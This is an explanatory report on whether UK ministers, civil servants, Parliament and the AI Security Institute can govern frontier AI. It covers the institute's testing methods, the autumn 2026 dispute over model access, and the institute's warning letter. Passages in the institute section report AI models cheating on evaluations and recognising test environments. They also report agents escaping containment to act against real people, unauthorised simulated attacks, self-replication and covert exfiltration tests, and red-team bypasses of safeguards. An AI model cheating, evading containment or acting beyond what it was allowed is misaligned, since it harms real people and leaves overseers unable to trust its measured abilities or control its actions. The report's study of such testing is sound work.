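# Can the British state govern advanced AI? The capacity of UK ministers, civil servants and Parliament

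## Who governs advanced AI in Britain, and what capacity means

The United Kingdom has no single authority for artificial intelligence. Ministers set policy, civil servants advise them and carry it out, regulators police the use of AI in their own sectors, and Parliament makes the law and questions ministers. The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body whose scientists test the most capable AI models, but it is not a regulator.

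Those models are called frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A handful of companies make them, most of them American. The term is relative, so a model that counted as frontier AI in 2024 may be ordinary by 2026. The systems AISI chooses to test give a fair idea of what the term covers. By December 2025 the institute had examined more than 30, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), and most were large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT.

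The main dates are these:

- November 2023: world leaders meet at Bletchley Park for the first AI Safety Summit, and Rishi Sunak's government founds the institute.
- 2024: Labour promises a law on the most powerful models in its election manifesto, and wins office.
- July 2026: Andy Burnham succeeds Keir Starmer as prime minister.
- 30 November 2026: Burnham warns MPs that AI may outrun human control.

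### Ministers, officials, regulators and Parliament

*The Civil Service code* makes officials accountable to ministers, who are in turn accountable to Parliament. Officials win their posts on merit in open competition, stay when the government changes, and must serve ministers of any party equally well. Ministers are politicians, nearly all of them members of the Commons or the Lords, and the prime minister chooses and removes them. According to the Institute for Government, a think tank, officials advise and ministers take the final decision on every matter of policy. A minister can take charge of AI without understanding it, so the arrangement relies on someone who does understand it being close enough to the minister to be heard.

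It also limits what experts inside government can tell anyone else. Officials who appear before a parliamentary committee speak for their ministers, and under government guidance MPs should not ask for their personal view of a policy. The Institute for Government's *Ministerial accountability* notes that Parliament has never formally accepted this guidance and that many members resent it. Still, an MP who asks a government scientist whether ministers are doing enough about AI usually won't get an answer. So it mattered that Burnham himself asked AISI to publish its warning to him in November 2026.

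Regulators, such as Ofcom in communications and the Financial Conduct Authority in finance, work at some distance from ministers and enforce rules in a particular field. The government's position is that these existing bodies regulate AI and that AISI's findings inform their work. A minister restated this in the Lords in January 2026, in an exchange reproduced by Westminster Brief. A minister also told the Joint Committee on Human Rights, in evidence on the UK Parliament site, that AISI often speaks to Ofcom for this purpose.

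Parliament has two Houses. Voters elect the Commons, and a government needs the support of a majority there to survive. The unelected Lords revise bills and examine policy. They cannot block taxes, and since 1949 they have been able to delay most other bills for only about a year, as the Institute for Government explains in its account of the Parliament Acts. A government with a Commons majority can therefore pass nearly any law it wants, if it is willing to spend the time.

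MPs and peers check ministers through questions, debates and select committees, which are standing groups that take evidence and publish reports. Most Commons committees have up to 11 members and examine one department's spending, policies and administration, according to UK Parliament's *Select Committees*. Lords committees cover subjects instead. Only backbenchers may sit on select committees, and the government undertakes to answer each report within about 60 days, though it often takes longer. Committees can call for people and papers, but they cannot force a minister to attend, and the Institute for Government's *Select committees* reports a general view that they cannot enforce a summons on anyone else either. They rely instead on the embarrassment of refusing, which works well on a permanent secretary but perhaps less well on the head of a company in San Francisco.

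### Acts of Parliament and ministers' rules

British law comes in two main forms, and the difference matters for a technology that changes every few months. Primary legislation consists of Acts of Parliament, which start as bills that both Houses debate and can amend line by line. Delegated legislation consists of rules that ministers make under powers given to them by an earlier Act, usually in a document called a statutory instrument.

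Parliament has no time to legislate on every technical detail, and the Hansard Society, a charity that researches Parliament, calls delegated legislation a necessary feature of modern government in its guide *Delegated Legislation*. When a dangerous new drug appears, for example, ministers can add it to the list of banned substances without a new Act. An AI law could work the same way, with the principle in the Act and the definition of a dangerous model in rules that ministers revise as the technology changes.

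Parliament gives up control over the content of statutory instruments. Members can approve or reject one but, with very few exceptions, they cannot amend it. Ministers and other authorised bodies make about 3,500 a year, and only about 1,000 of these come before Parliament, according to UK Parliament figures. Around three quarters of the instruments that Parliament scrutinises take effect unless either House votes them down within a set period, usually 40 days, and the government does not have to find time for the vote. The rest need active approval, and the Commons usually debates them for at most 90 minutes in a temporary committee. Its members are usually not experts, according to the Institute for Government's *Secondary legislation*. The Hansard Society counted 16 rejections by either House between 1950 and June 2022. The Commons has not rejected an instrument since 1979.

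A government that wants to keep pace with AI has good reason to ask for wide delegated powers, which Parliament has good reason to refuse if it wants to supervise the government. Careful drafting of the legislation cannot remove this conflict.

### Why frontier AI is hard for a state to govern

Companies hold most of the relevant knowledge. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute to a 2023 meeting between Sunak and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. They told him that AI's abilities were accelerating, at a pace that he recalled surprised even them. The prime minister learned about a matter of national security from the people selling the product because hardly anyone else could have told him. DeepMind is based in London but has an American owner.

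Britain does not intend to close that gap by building its own frontier language model. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told a committee in July 2026 that the government was not trying to spend huge sums of public money on one and preferred areas such as drug discovery, where Britain is strong. The chair replied that the country might then be relying on others, according to the transcript published by UK Parliament.

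Even a perfectly informed regulator would have no settled science of AI safety to adopt from the companies. AISI told Burnham in a letter, quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems.

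AI is also improving quickly. The best models completed under 9 per cent of apprentice-level cyber security tasks in 2023 and about half in 2025, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a statement giving results from two years of testing. The statement came from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which housed the institute until Burnham abolished the department in July 2026. It also reported that the length of some cyber tasks that models could finish without human direction was doubling roughly every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had dropped below five months, and the strongest models released since then have improved faster still, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

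A government announces its main bills in the King's Speech, which opens each parliamentary session. The present session began in May 2026, and a legal commentary on Mondaq does not expect the next speech before late 2027. Over those roughly eighteen months, the length of the tasks that models can complete would grow about fivefold if it doubled every eight months, and about twelvefold if it doubled every five. These figures extrapolate from a single measure in a single field, and the trend could break. But a bill drafted around the models of one session would probably have to be enforced against rather different ones.

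### Five parts of capacity

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out what it decides. For frontier AI it has five parts: technical knowledge, access to models, legal power, coordination and speed, and accountability to Parliament. A government may be good at one and very bad at another, so a single verdict on whether Britain "can govern AI" is not very informative.

The first element of capacity is technical knowledge, which includes whether anyone in government can establish what a new model is able to do without taking the developer's word for it. The AI Security Institute's test results are the best evidence that someone can. The institute describes itself as the largest government team in the world for AI safety and security research, and its American counterpart has about an eighth of its budget, according to the Associated Press report in WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the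 world is at an AI tipping point*. But the institute's expertise does not ensure that anyone with technical knowledge is present when ministers make decisions. Politico's Andrew McDonald, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, called Narayan the government's "highest-profile (only?) AI-understander". The skills, pay and turnover of ordinary civil servants are therefore as relevant to judging the government's technical knowledge as the institute's publications are.

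The main question about access is whether the state could examine a model before release if the developer did not want it to. When Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, gave the institute its present name in February 2025, he said that its work was "rooted in" its partnerships with frontier companies (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*). Either side can end such a partnership. In September 2026, news emerged that Anthropic had not submitted its model Claude Mythos 5.1 to the institute for testing before release. The same month, after AI researchers had warned of catastrophe and a former minister had called for a treaty on superintelligence, a Cabinet Office spokesperson said that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners" (AJ Bell, *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*). The state's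 access should be judged by how often companies have shared their models, how early and on what terms.

Legal power here means what a minister could order a frontier developer to do tomorrow, and under which Act. The evidence is in the statute book and the regulators' remits. In May 2026 a minister told the Commons, in an exchange on Westminster Brief, that a series of regulations already covers AI "at the point of use", with some voluntary requirements on top. The point of use is where a bank or a website uses a model, as distinct from the point of manufacture, where a company trains the model and tests it internally. The chair of the Commons science committee raised this gap in September 2026, in a letter on the UK Parliament site. After an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the chair asked what reporting rules applied and whether voluntary commitments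 were still enough.

Coordination and speed here mean how quickly a warning gets from the people who understand it to the people who must act on it. The AI Security Institute (2026) dated its letter to Burnham 29 November; he read parts of it to MPs the next day and announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. That was fast, but the institute had to reach only one man, and it had moved into the Cabinet Office in July, as the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* lists. Getting the rest of government to act is harder, because it includes hundreds of departments, agencies and other public bodies. Better evidence comes from how government handled the incidents of 2026, including the November cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, and from how often responsibility for AI has changed hands.

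A good test of accountability to Parliament is whether MPs would discover that ministers had misjudged AI in time to change the result. Burnham's appearance on 30 November before the Liaison Committee, which consists of the select committee chairs, does not settle this, because he brought the warning to them himself. A stronger test would be a warning that a minister preferred to keep quiet. We can get some idea of how such a case might go from committee reports and the replies to them, written questions, members' own knowledge of AI, and Parliament's handling of other recent major policies.

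### Inability and unwillingness

A government may fail to act on AI because it is unable to or because it does not want to, and critics often do not separate the two. In December 2025 more than 100 parliamentarians called for tighter rules. Lord Goldsmith, a leader of the campaign, said that governments were far behind the companies. DSIT replied, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*, that AI is already regulated. Goldsmith was criticising governments' competence and DSIT was defending a policy, so both could be right.

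A rough way to tell a lack of will from a lack of capacity is to ask whether something would happen within months if the prime minister wanted it done. If it would, the government had lacked the will.

By this test, Labour's failure to pass its promised AI law looks mostly like unwillingness. Its manifesto promised binding regulation on the "handful of companies" that develop the most powerful models. Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026) records a speaker in the Lords complaining that the government had "stalled", and there was still no bill that autumn. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), an argument from inside the party for keeping the promise, blames "competing priorities". But the government included powers over unregulated chatbots in the Crime and Policing Act 2026, so it can evidently legislate on AI when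 it chooses to. President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, and a British law on American companies might harm Britain in other ways. American pressure makes legislating harder, but the government could still choose to do it.

By contrast, the government could not have obtained Anthropic's untested model that week, however keen Downing Street was, because no general AI Act existed to compel the company. It lacked that power largely because ministers had earlier decided not to legislate, or had put off deciding. AI develops so quickly that unwillingness to legislate can leave the state unable to act only two years later.

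Conversely, a lack of knowledge can be mistaken for a decision. Burnham told the Liaison Committee that he "had to be persuaded" to appoint an AI minister to the Cabinet, because he had not been convinced of the need. In July, his reluctance would have looked like an ordinary judgement about priorities. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules* reports that by November he was "extremely relieved" to have made the appointment, and that he credited Narayan with raising everyone's understanding of the issues far above its level a few months before.

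## The AI Security Institute: how government learns what frontier models can do

The AI Security Institute's job is to find out what AI models can do and tell the government. Narayan described it similarly in a written answer in April 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), saying that the institute builds an evidence base on the risks that informs the government's decisions. It cannot stop a company from releasing a model or make a company hand one over.

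The UK government set up its own institute to test frontier models rather than pay a university or a private firm to do it. Its founding paper of 2023, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, argued that only governments can run tests that touch on national security, because the testers need very sensitive knowledge. To judge whether a chatbot's answer would help a terrorist, for example, a tester has to know which parts are hard to find elsewhere and which are wrong.

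### Staff and money

The institute competes for staff with companies that offer some researchers millions of dollars. Ordinary civil service salaries would not attract many of these researchers, so the institute adds a "technical talent allowance". In one recent advertisement, the allowance raises the salary at the lowest technical grade from £39,850 to between £65,000 and £75,000. Nobody below the senior leadership can earn more than £145,000, according to The Star, and many of the staff turned down much higher pay to join.

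The institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts, but policy and operations staff must meet the usual civil service nationality rules. Not every post requires security vetting, but the highest level usually requires ten years of residence in the UK. A recruit who has just moved from San Francisco could therefore test models for years without seeing the most secret intelligence about the people who might misuse them.

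The institute's senior staff have come from AI companies, academia and government. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, led a governance team at OpenAI and also served as Keir Starmer's AI adviser. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, the research director, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Adam Beaumont, who was interim director until at least May 2026, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Henry de Zoete was director by September.

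Published figures for the institute's size differ because they cover different groups of staff. The AI Security Institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, plus teams for policy, operations and strategy. The Star's figure of "roughly 100 employees" probably covers only the technical staff, while another figure of about 250 presumably includes everyone. The technical team has grown quickly, from just over 30 researchers in May 2024.

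The institute puts its funding at £66 million per financial year. The larger figures of £360 million, which The Star reported in May 2026, and £240 million, sometimes given for 2025, are almost certainly totals for several years. At £66 million a year, the first would last about five and a half years and the second a little over three and a half. The institute also has priority access to a public computing programme worth more than £1.5 billion. The latest Budget put £500 million into testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, which gives one sum for all of these, so it is not clear how much will go to the institute.

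The institute's American counterpart receives about $10 million a year, much less than the British institute. It used to be called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and WSOC-TV gives its present name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its advantage is that nearly all the companies it deals with are subject to American law, and the events of autumn 2026 showed how much that matters.

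### From a company's model to a minister's briefing

The institute first negotiates voluntary agreements with companies to share their models, often before release. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company as among the first to sign with both the US and UK governments. Google DeepMind extended its partnership in December 2025, and Microsoft announced one in May 2026. In return, the companies have their models tested by experts who know things about weapons and hostile states that a company would struggle to learn for itself.

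The extent of the institute's access to the companies' internal work is less clear. It claims "privileged access to their development approaches", but The Star reported that the institute's researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained and created. Both could be true if companies explain their safety procedures but keep training secret. Even then, the institute would know little about how the finished models it examines were made.

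The institute then tests models by subject. In cyber security, its staff and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence body, first describe attacks that would do serious damage. They then list the skills a model would need to help with those attacks and build tasks to measure each skill. By May 2025, when it published *Our Research Agenda*, the institute had more than 80 automated cyber tests. These are quick enough to run before a release, but they often fail to show the full extent of what a model can do. So hacking and AI specialists also work with the model by hand to see how little human help it needs. The institute has since built cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model must carry out an attack from beginning to end.

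The AI Security Institute tests models on more than 280 open-ended questions each in biology and chemistry. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares their answers with those of people with doctorates, who score 38 per cent in biology and 48 per cent in chemistry. The institute also has models write laboratory procedures, which it marks on a ten-point scale where anything below five lacks an essential step. Scientists tried some of these procedures in a laboratory to check that the ones with good marks worked.

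To test whether a model will help with ordinary crime, the institute sends it many versions of criminal requests, and a second language model sorts the replies into refusals, weak answers and substantial ones. As of 2025 this test covered only single questions in text, so it would have missed any further help a criminal could get by asking follow-up questions.

Staff who test for loss of control borrow methods from the nuclear and aviation industries. They break a feared outcome, such as a model copying itself across the internet, into component skills and test each one on mock websites and networks. One set of 50 self-replication tasks includes testing whether a model can secretly copy out the files that make up an AI model while appearing to do another job.

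A separate team attacks the safeguards that companies add to stop misuse. In May 2026 The Star reported that this team, led by Xander Davies, had recently got past the cyber safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. The team tells the company about such weaknesses, and the company tries to fix them and reports back. By March 2026 the institute had found many vulnerabilities, according to Narayan's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The institute has good reason to keep the details private, because publishing them would help people misuse the models. But outsiders then have to rely on the institute and the company to say whether a fix worked.

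The institute therefore publishes only a selection of its work. It has said that it cannot disclose the full scope of its methods, and it shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies. In the trends report, it pooled results and avoided comparing developers. During 2026 it became more willing to name models, and published evaluations of systems from Anthropic, OpenAI and the Chinese company Moonshot.

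In the last step, the institute briefs policy officials, the national security agencies and allied governments on its findings. Its *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* job notice advertised "direct lines to No. 10", and for a time Leung held jobs at both the institute and No. 10. The institute's move in July 2026, which Computer Weekly reported, put it in the same organisation as the officials who serve the prime minister.

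MPs have found the institute harder to reach. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons Business and Trade Committee, asked for a meeting in July 2026 and had no confirmation until September. The institute then offered a date when Parliament was not sitting. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained to de Zoete that public institutions should not treat Parliament this way. The committee needed the evidence to finish an inquiry, though an organisation of this size testing several new models may well have been busy.

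### What the tests told government

The trends report of December 2025 covered models released between 2022 and October 2025. Staff usually ran each task ten times per model and tracked the best score that any model had reached. These were among its main findings:

| Test | Earlier result | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% completed (late 2023) | Over 40% |
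| Simplified self-replication tasks | 5% success (2023) | 60% |
| Open-ended biology questions | Below doctorate-holders (2022) | Up to 60% above them |
| Expert-level cyber tasks | None completed | First model succeeds |

In one experiment, non-experts who used frontier models to write a procedure for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with a group who had only the internet. The confidence interval ran from 2.8 to 7.9, so the effect was large even at the lower end. Writing a feasible procedure is still some way from carrying it out, which requires equipment, materials and practical skill.

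The findings on safeguards were probably the most useful part for ministers. The institute broke through the protections on every system it tested, but for some kinds of malicious request, one model took 40 times as much expert effort as another released six months earlier. Companies can evidently make their models much harder to misuse with effort, which suggests that they could meet minimum standards if the government set them.

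Such standards would have less effect on open models, which anyone can download and alter. The trends report put these four to eight months behind the best closed models. In 2026 the AI Security Institute measured the lag in cyber skills at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. So when the institute finds a dangerous ability in a closed model, the government has perhaps half a year to prepare before an open model can do something similar.

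The institute was able to use such a warning in April 2026. Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview but kept it from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The institute was the only government body outside the United States with access. Six days after the announcement, it reported that Mythos was somewhat better than earlier models at short hacking puzzles and much better at multi-step attacks. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete one of the institute's simulations, a 32-step attack on a corporate network, much faster than the 20 hours or so a skilled person would need.

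The institute cautioned that it had tested Mythos under controlled conditions and had given it explicit instructions and access to the target, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. A real attacker would have to gain access first and would face defenders. But the model did better when the testers gave it more computing power, so the published scores may have understated what a well-funded attacker could achieve.

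Ministers acted on the findings within days. *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), an open letter to business leaders dated 15 April, warned that AI models were becoming able to do hacking work that used to require rare expertise. It asked company boards to take responsibility for their defences. Without the institute, Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, and Dan Jarvis, then security minister, would have had little evidence beyond Anthropic's description of its own product. This is the clearest case so far of the arrangement working as its founders intended.

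The institute's tests are becoming harder to trust, as it has openly acknowledged. In July 2026 it reported finding models that cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is. Limits on computing power can make it look less capable, and the institute found that raising them changed both the measured ability and the apparent speed of progress. Models may also notice that they are being tested. In April an agent in one of the institute's sealed test environments named the institute and identified one of its operators.

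Testing can also do harm, so an institute that runs the most dangerous models to measure them needs to be very good at containing them. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, the institute failed to contain agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5, which took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute disclosed the incident, investigated the cause and tightened its security, but acknowledged on 1 October that work remained.

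### Voluntary access and the dispute of autumn 2026

Trouble over access began in June 2026, when the US government temporarily barred foreign users from Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5. On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 to approved partners only, and about a week later the Financial Times reported that the British institute had not received it. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the company had declined to submit the model. Anthropic had never before left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

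De Zoete gave the institute's account in a letter to Byrne, writing that Anthropic had made clear at the time of the release that no organisation outside the US had access to Mythos 5.1. He said the institute was still in daily contact with the company and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. The Cabinet Office also said Astra had been tested before release, in a 9 September statement carried by LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. So the institute had lost access to Anthropic's most sensitive model but kept access to Astra.

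It is unclear why Anthropic held the model back. Some British officials suspected that the US administration had asked it to, according to *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a summary of the Financial Times report by the Azerbaijani outlet Minval Politika. Nobody had confirmed this. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to widen access for partners at home and abroad.

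The evidence of American involvement is stronger for the next round. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the institute until US authorities had tested them. A senior American official told Politico that these were American companies and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. A British official then confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose report Business Standard carried as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

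The American official's account fits the testing of GPT-6 Astra only if US testers had seen that model first. They may have, because the request as reported set an order of testing and did not ban sharing. But British testing could still be useless if the American review ended just before a release, because the institute would get the model too late to influence anything.

On 12 October Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not name the others. He said that ministers had spent weeks in talks with the US government and the companies "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. Ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely, as The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister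 says* noted, so it is hard to say exactly what the talks recovered. Narayan was careful about how long the access would last, saying that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

The dispute showed that voluntary access depends on more than the goodwill of companies. Even if a company was willing to share a model and the institute was ready to test it, a third party in Washington could prevent the test. The institute can test most models once they launch publicly, but it could not test a public version of Mythos 5.1 because Anthropic restricted the model to approved partners even after release. Companies restrict models this way when they think them unusually dangerous, so voluntary access is most likely to fail for the models that Britain most needs to examine.

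In an exchange in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, MPs pressed for enforceable standards to replace voluntary ones. A law could oblige companies to share models, but it would not by itself settle what happens if American authorities order the same company to refuse. In a Lords debate reproduced in the same publication, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI, proposed a British model instead, because restrictions on American ones "will happen again". A British model would make Britain less dependent on foreign AI for its own use, but it would not help the AI Security Institute learn what Mythos can do, and other people would still be using Mythos.

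### The letter to the prime minister

By late November the institute had moved from measuring particular models to judging the whole field. Its letter to Burnham, which the government published on 30 November, was about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors without human involvement. AI companies already use their models to help make the next ones. The institute wrote that this trend was accelerating and that full self-improvement had "come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times.

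The letter's central conclusion was that AI could, on its current course, advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, with potentially significant harm. The institute said it believed this but remained "highly uncertain", and it gave no date. The letter also warned that signs of self-improvement may become available only once the process has begun, according to Politico's account as relayed by UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*. If so, a minister will have to either act late or defend a decision made without clear evidence.

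The institute was more definite about safety techniques. It found no reliable evidence that current methods would be adequate for much stronger systems, and it wrote that no known method fully ensures that models behave as their developers intend. The second point comes from a German news summary, HeadTopics' *KI-Watchdog warnt vor selbstentwickelnden Nachfolgern*, but it is consistent with what the institute had already published. In September, for example, the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

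The institute's low opinion of current techniques deserves more confidence than the letter's forecast about self-improvement, because it rests on three years of testing safeguards and model behaviour. The forecast has less evidence behind it. The measured trend that ITPro reported alongside the warning is that models can finish increasingly long cyber tasks alone. A model that can manage a longer attack is probably better at other long programming jobs too, including AI research. But the institute mostly has to rely on what the companies choose to share about how much of their own research AI now does.

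None of this makes the warning wrong, and an institute that spoke only when it was certain would be of little use to a prime minister. The letter has already given the institute a new task, which is to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Until now it has mainly reported on models' capabilities, but this task will require it to say how companies should act.

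### Whether former company staff can judge the companies

Some critics distrust the institute because of its closeness to the industry. Several of its leaders used to work for the companies whose models it tests. Ian Hogarth, its co-founder and chair, was an early investor in Anthropic. Staff who describe the job as a "tour of duty" may expect to return to the industry, which would give them a reason to avoid offending a future employer. In a letter published by UK Parliament, the chair of the Commons science committee has raised related questions about Matt Clifford, a former prime ministerial adviser with a new lobbying role.

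Hogarth sold his Anthropic shares after he joined the institute. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and by May 2026 was heading for $900 billion, so selling cost him a great deal. The institute's defenders can also point out that it has published unflattering results about the leading companies, including the GPT-6 Astra finding, which came within weeks of OpenAI letting it test that model before release. And most people who know how to examine a frontier model learned by working on one. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) said in the institute's favour that its researchers could look for dangers away from the conflicts of interest they would face in industry.

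These replies deal with money fairly well but do less about shared beliefs. People who have worked at OpenAI or Anthropic may have absorbed those companies' view of which dangers matter most, and may take extreme future capabilities more seriously than an economist or a trade unionist would. A harsh test result does not rule out this influence, since the companies' own leaders often say that AI is dangerous. The institute's hiring from the intelligence agencies and universities helps, but outsiders could judge better if it published more of its evidence.

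The institute's need for continued access to models is probably a greater threat to its independence than its staff's previous jobs. A tester that depends on the goodwill of a few companies has a reason to be tactful. There is no evidence that the institute has softened a finding, and what we know of the autumn dispute suggests that it arose from American policy rather than from a company punishing criticism. But much of the institute's work is private, so a softened finding would be hard to detect. A legal right to test would remove the temptation to soften findings, which is an argument for one even if every company cooperates.

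### One expert body in a large government

The other objection is that the institute, though good, is little evidence of how capable the government is. Leung herself has said that the speed of the technology, compared with that of the institutions that have to respond, keeps her up at night. Around a hundred specialists can tell a minister that a model is able to attack a corporate network, but they cannot repair the computers of every department and hospital, and they have no authority over the people who run them.

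Ministers can reply that the institute's knowledge does spread. It works with the NCSC on how defenders can use AI, and the government has begun to use frontier models on its own systems. Narayan said in October that two pilots had helped find and deal with more than a thousand vulnerabilities, and that the government's central monitoring service had cut the time to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. That improvement is fast by Whitehall's standards, but an attacker with a capable model may need less than eight days to exploit a weakness.

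The response to the institute's warning about Mythos is a fair measure of how far its knowledge had spread. In April, ministers under Burnham's predecessor wrote to businesses, using the warning to tell boards to attend to their cyber defences. In late November, a cyberattack forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline. Burnham said the attack's speed and nature suggested the attackers had used AI, though investigations were continuing. He then ordered a rapid review of every government department's cyber defences, more than seven months after ministers had written to businesses.

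## Ministers and departments: who decides on AI, and how often that changes

The AI Security Institute can tell ministers what a model can do, but ministers decide how to respond. The ministers responsible for AI have not stayed long in the job. Britain had three technology secretaries between February 2023 and July 2026, and Andy Burnham abolished the post and its department on his first day as prime minister.

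### How a minister gets the AI brief

The prime minister picks every minister, and nobody tests whether they know the subject. Formally, the monarch appoints them on the prime minister's advice and for no fixed term, according to *Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State for AI and Online Safety*, an encyclopaedia entry on the junior AI post. Nearly all ministers come from Parliament, which limits the choice to a few hundred people on the governing side. The prime minister also has to consider loyalty, rival wings of the party and debating skill. An outside expert can become a minister through the Lords, as Patrick Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, did in 2024 when Keir Starmer gave him a peerage and made him science minister.

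New ministers learn mainly from officials, who give them a pack of briefing papers on the first day and keep sending more. Ministers also bring in special advisers, temporary civil servants who, unlike permanent ones, are allowed to give party political advice. A special adviser's job ends when the minister's does, so a reshuffle removes both at once, and officials have to start again with people who may be new to the subject.

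Recent prime ministers have also had their own AI adviser. Matt Clifford advised both Rishi Sunak and Starmer, and left in July 2025 for personal reasons, according to *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* (Markson, 2025). Jade Leung of the AI Security Institute, which tests AI models, took over the next month. Under the terms in *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser*, she reported to both the prime minister and the technology secretary.

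Burnham promised in July 2026 to appoint an AI adviser. In late October he was still looking for someone to cover AI in the Downing Street policy unit, according to EconoTimes' *Burnham Seeks AI and Economic Advisers for Downing Street* (2026), which relayed a Guardian report. The job covered AI's effect on employment, its use in public services, and frontier AI. This may not be the post he promised in July, but it left the prime minister's office with a vacancy for an AI adviser about five weeks before he warned MPs that AI might outrun human control.

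### Fourteen months in post

| Minister | Job | Earlier career | Months in post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michelle Donelan | Technology secretary | Culture secretary | 17 |
| Peter Kyle | Technology secretary | Charity chief executive, then shadow technology secretary | 14 |
| Liz Kendall | Technology secretary | Work and pensions secretary | 10.5 |
| Viscount Camrose | AI minister | Hereditary peer | 16 |
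| Feryal Clark | AI minister | Deputy mayor of Hackney, then MP | 14 |
| Kanishka Narayan | AI minister | Civil servant and venture capitalist, then MP | 15 so far |

The three technology secretaries served just under 14 months on average, or a little over 10 if we count Chloe Smith, who covered Donelan's maternity leave for about three months in 2023. The AI ministers, who held a more junior post in the same department, averaged 15 months. This average is based on the dates for Camrose and Clark in *Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State for AI and Digital Government* and counts Narayan's time up to early December 2026.

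AI had little to do with the technology secretaries' departures. Donelan lost her seat at the 2024 election. Kyle went to the business department in Starmer's reshuffle of September 2025. Burnham removed Kendall on 20 July 2026 along with other senior ministers who had served Starmer, as The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet* reported.

The 2025 reshuffle was probably the most wasteful of these changes, because no election or new prime minister required it. Starmer replaced both the technology secretary and the AI minister after about a year, though Vallance stayed on as science minister. Computer Weekly's *Back to square one at DSIT* complained that he had thrown away a year of experience and industry's efforts to educate the ministers. Kendall inherited Labour's promised AI law. According to City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue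 UK’s broken AI policy*, the government appeared not to have published even a consultation on it. Ten months later, she passed responsibility for the promised law to her successors.

The AI minister's other duties changed with each appointment. Camrose was also responsible for intellectual property, Clark for digital government and Narayan, at first, for online safety. *Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State (Minister for AI and Online Safety)* lists six responsibilities for Narayan's old job, including semiconductors and the Intellectual Property Office. Sifted's *Kanishka Narayan made UK AI minister* mentions criticism that the job was too much for one junior minister.

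Narayan studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford and took a business degree at Stanford, according to Mint's *Who is Indian-origin MP Kanishka Narayan?*. Neither degree is technical, but his work as a venture capitalist would have taught him how technology companies raise money and make decisions. He has now spent longer on AI as a minister than Kendall did. Burnham kept him while removing most of Starmer's senior team, and keeping him may have done more for ministers' understanding of AI than anything else in the July reorganisation.

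### Where DSIT's work went

A machinery of government change creates or abolishes departments, or moves work between them. The prime minister needs almost nobody's permission to make one. In most cases he must lay an order before Parliament, but it takes effect unless MPs object, according to the Institute for Government's *What is a machinery of government change?*. Other countries often set tighter limits on such changes.

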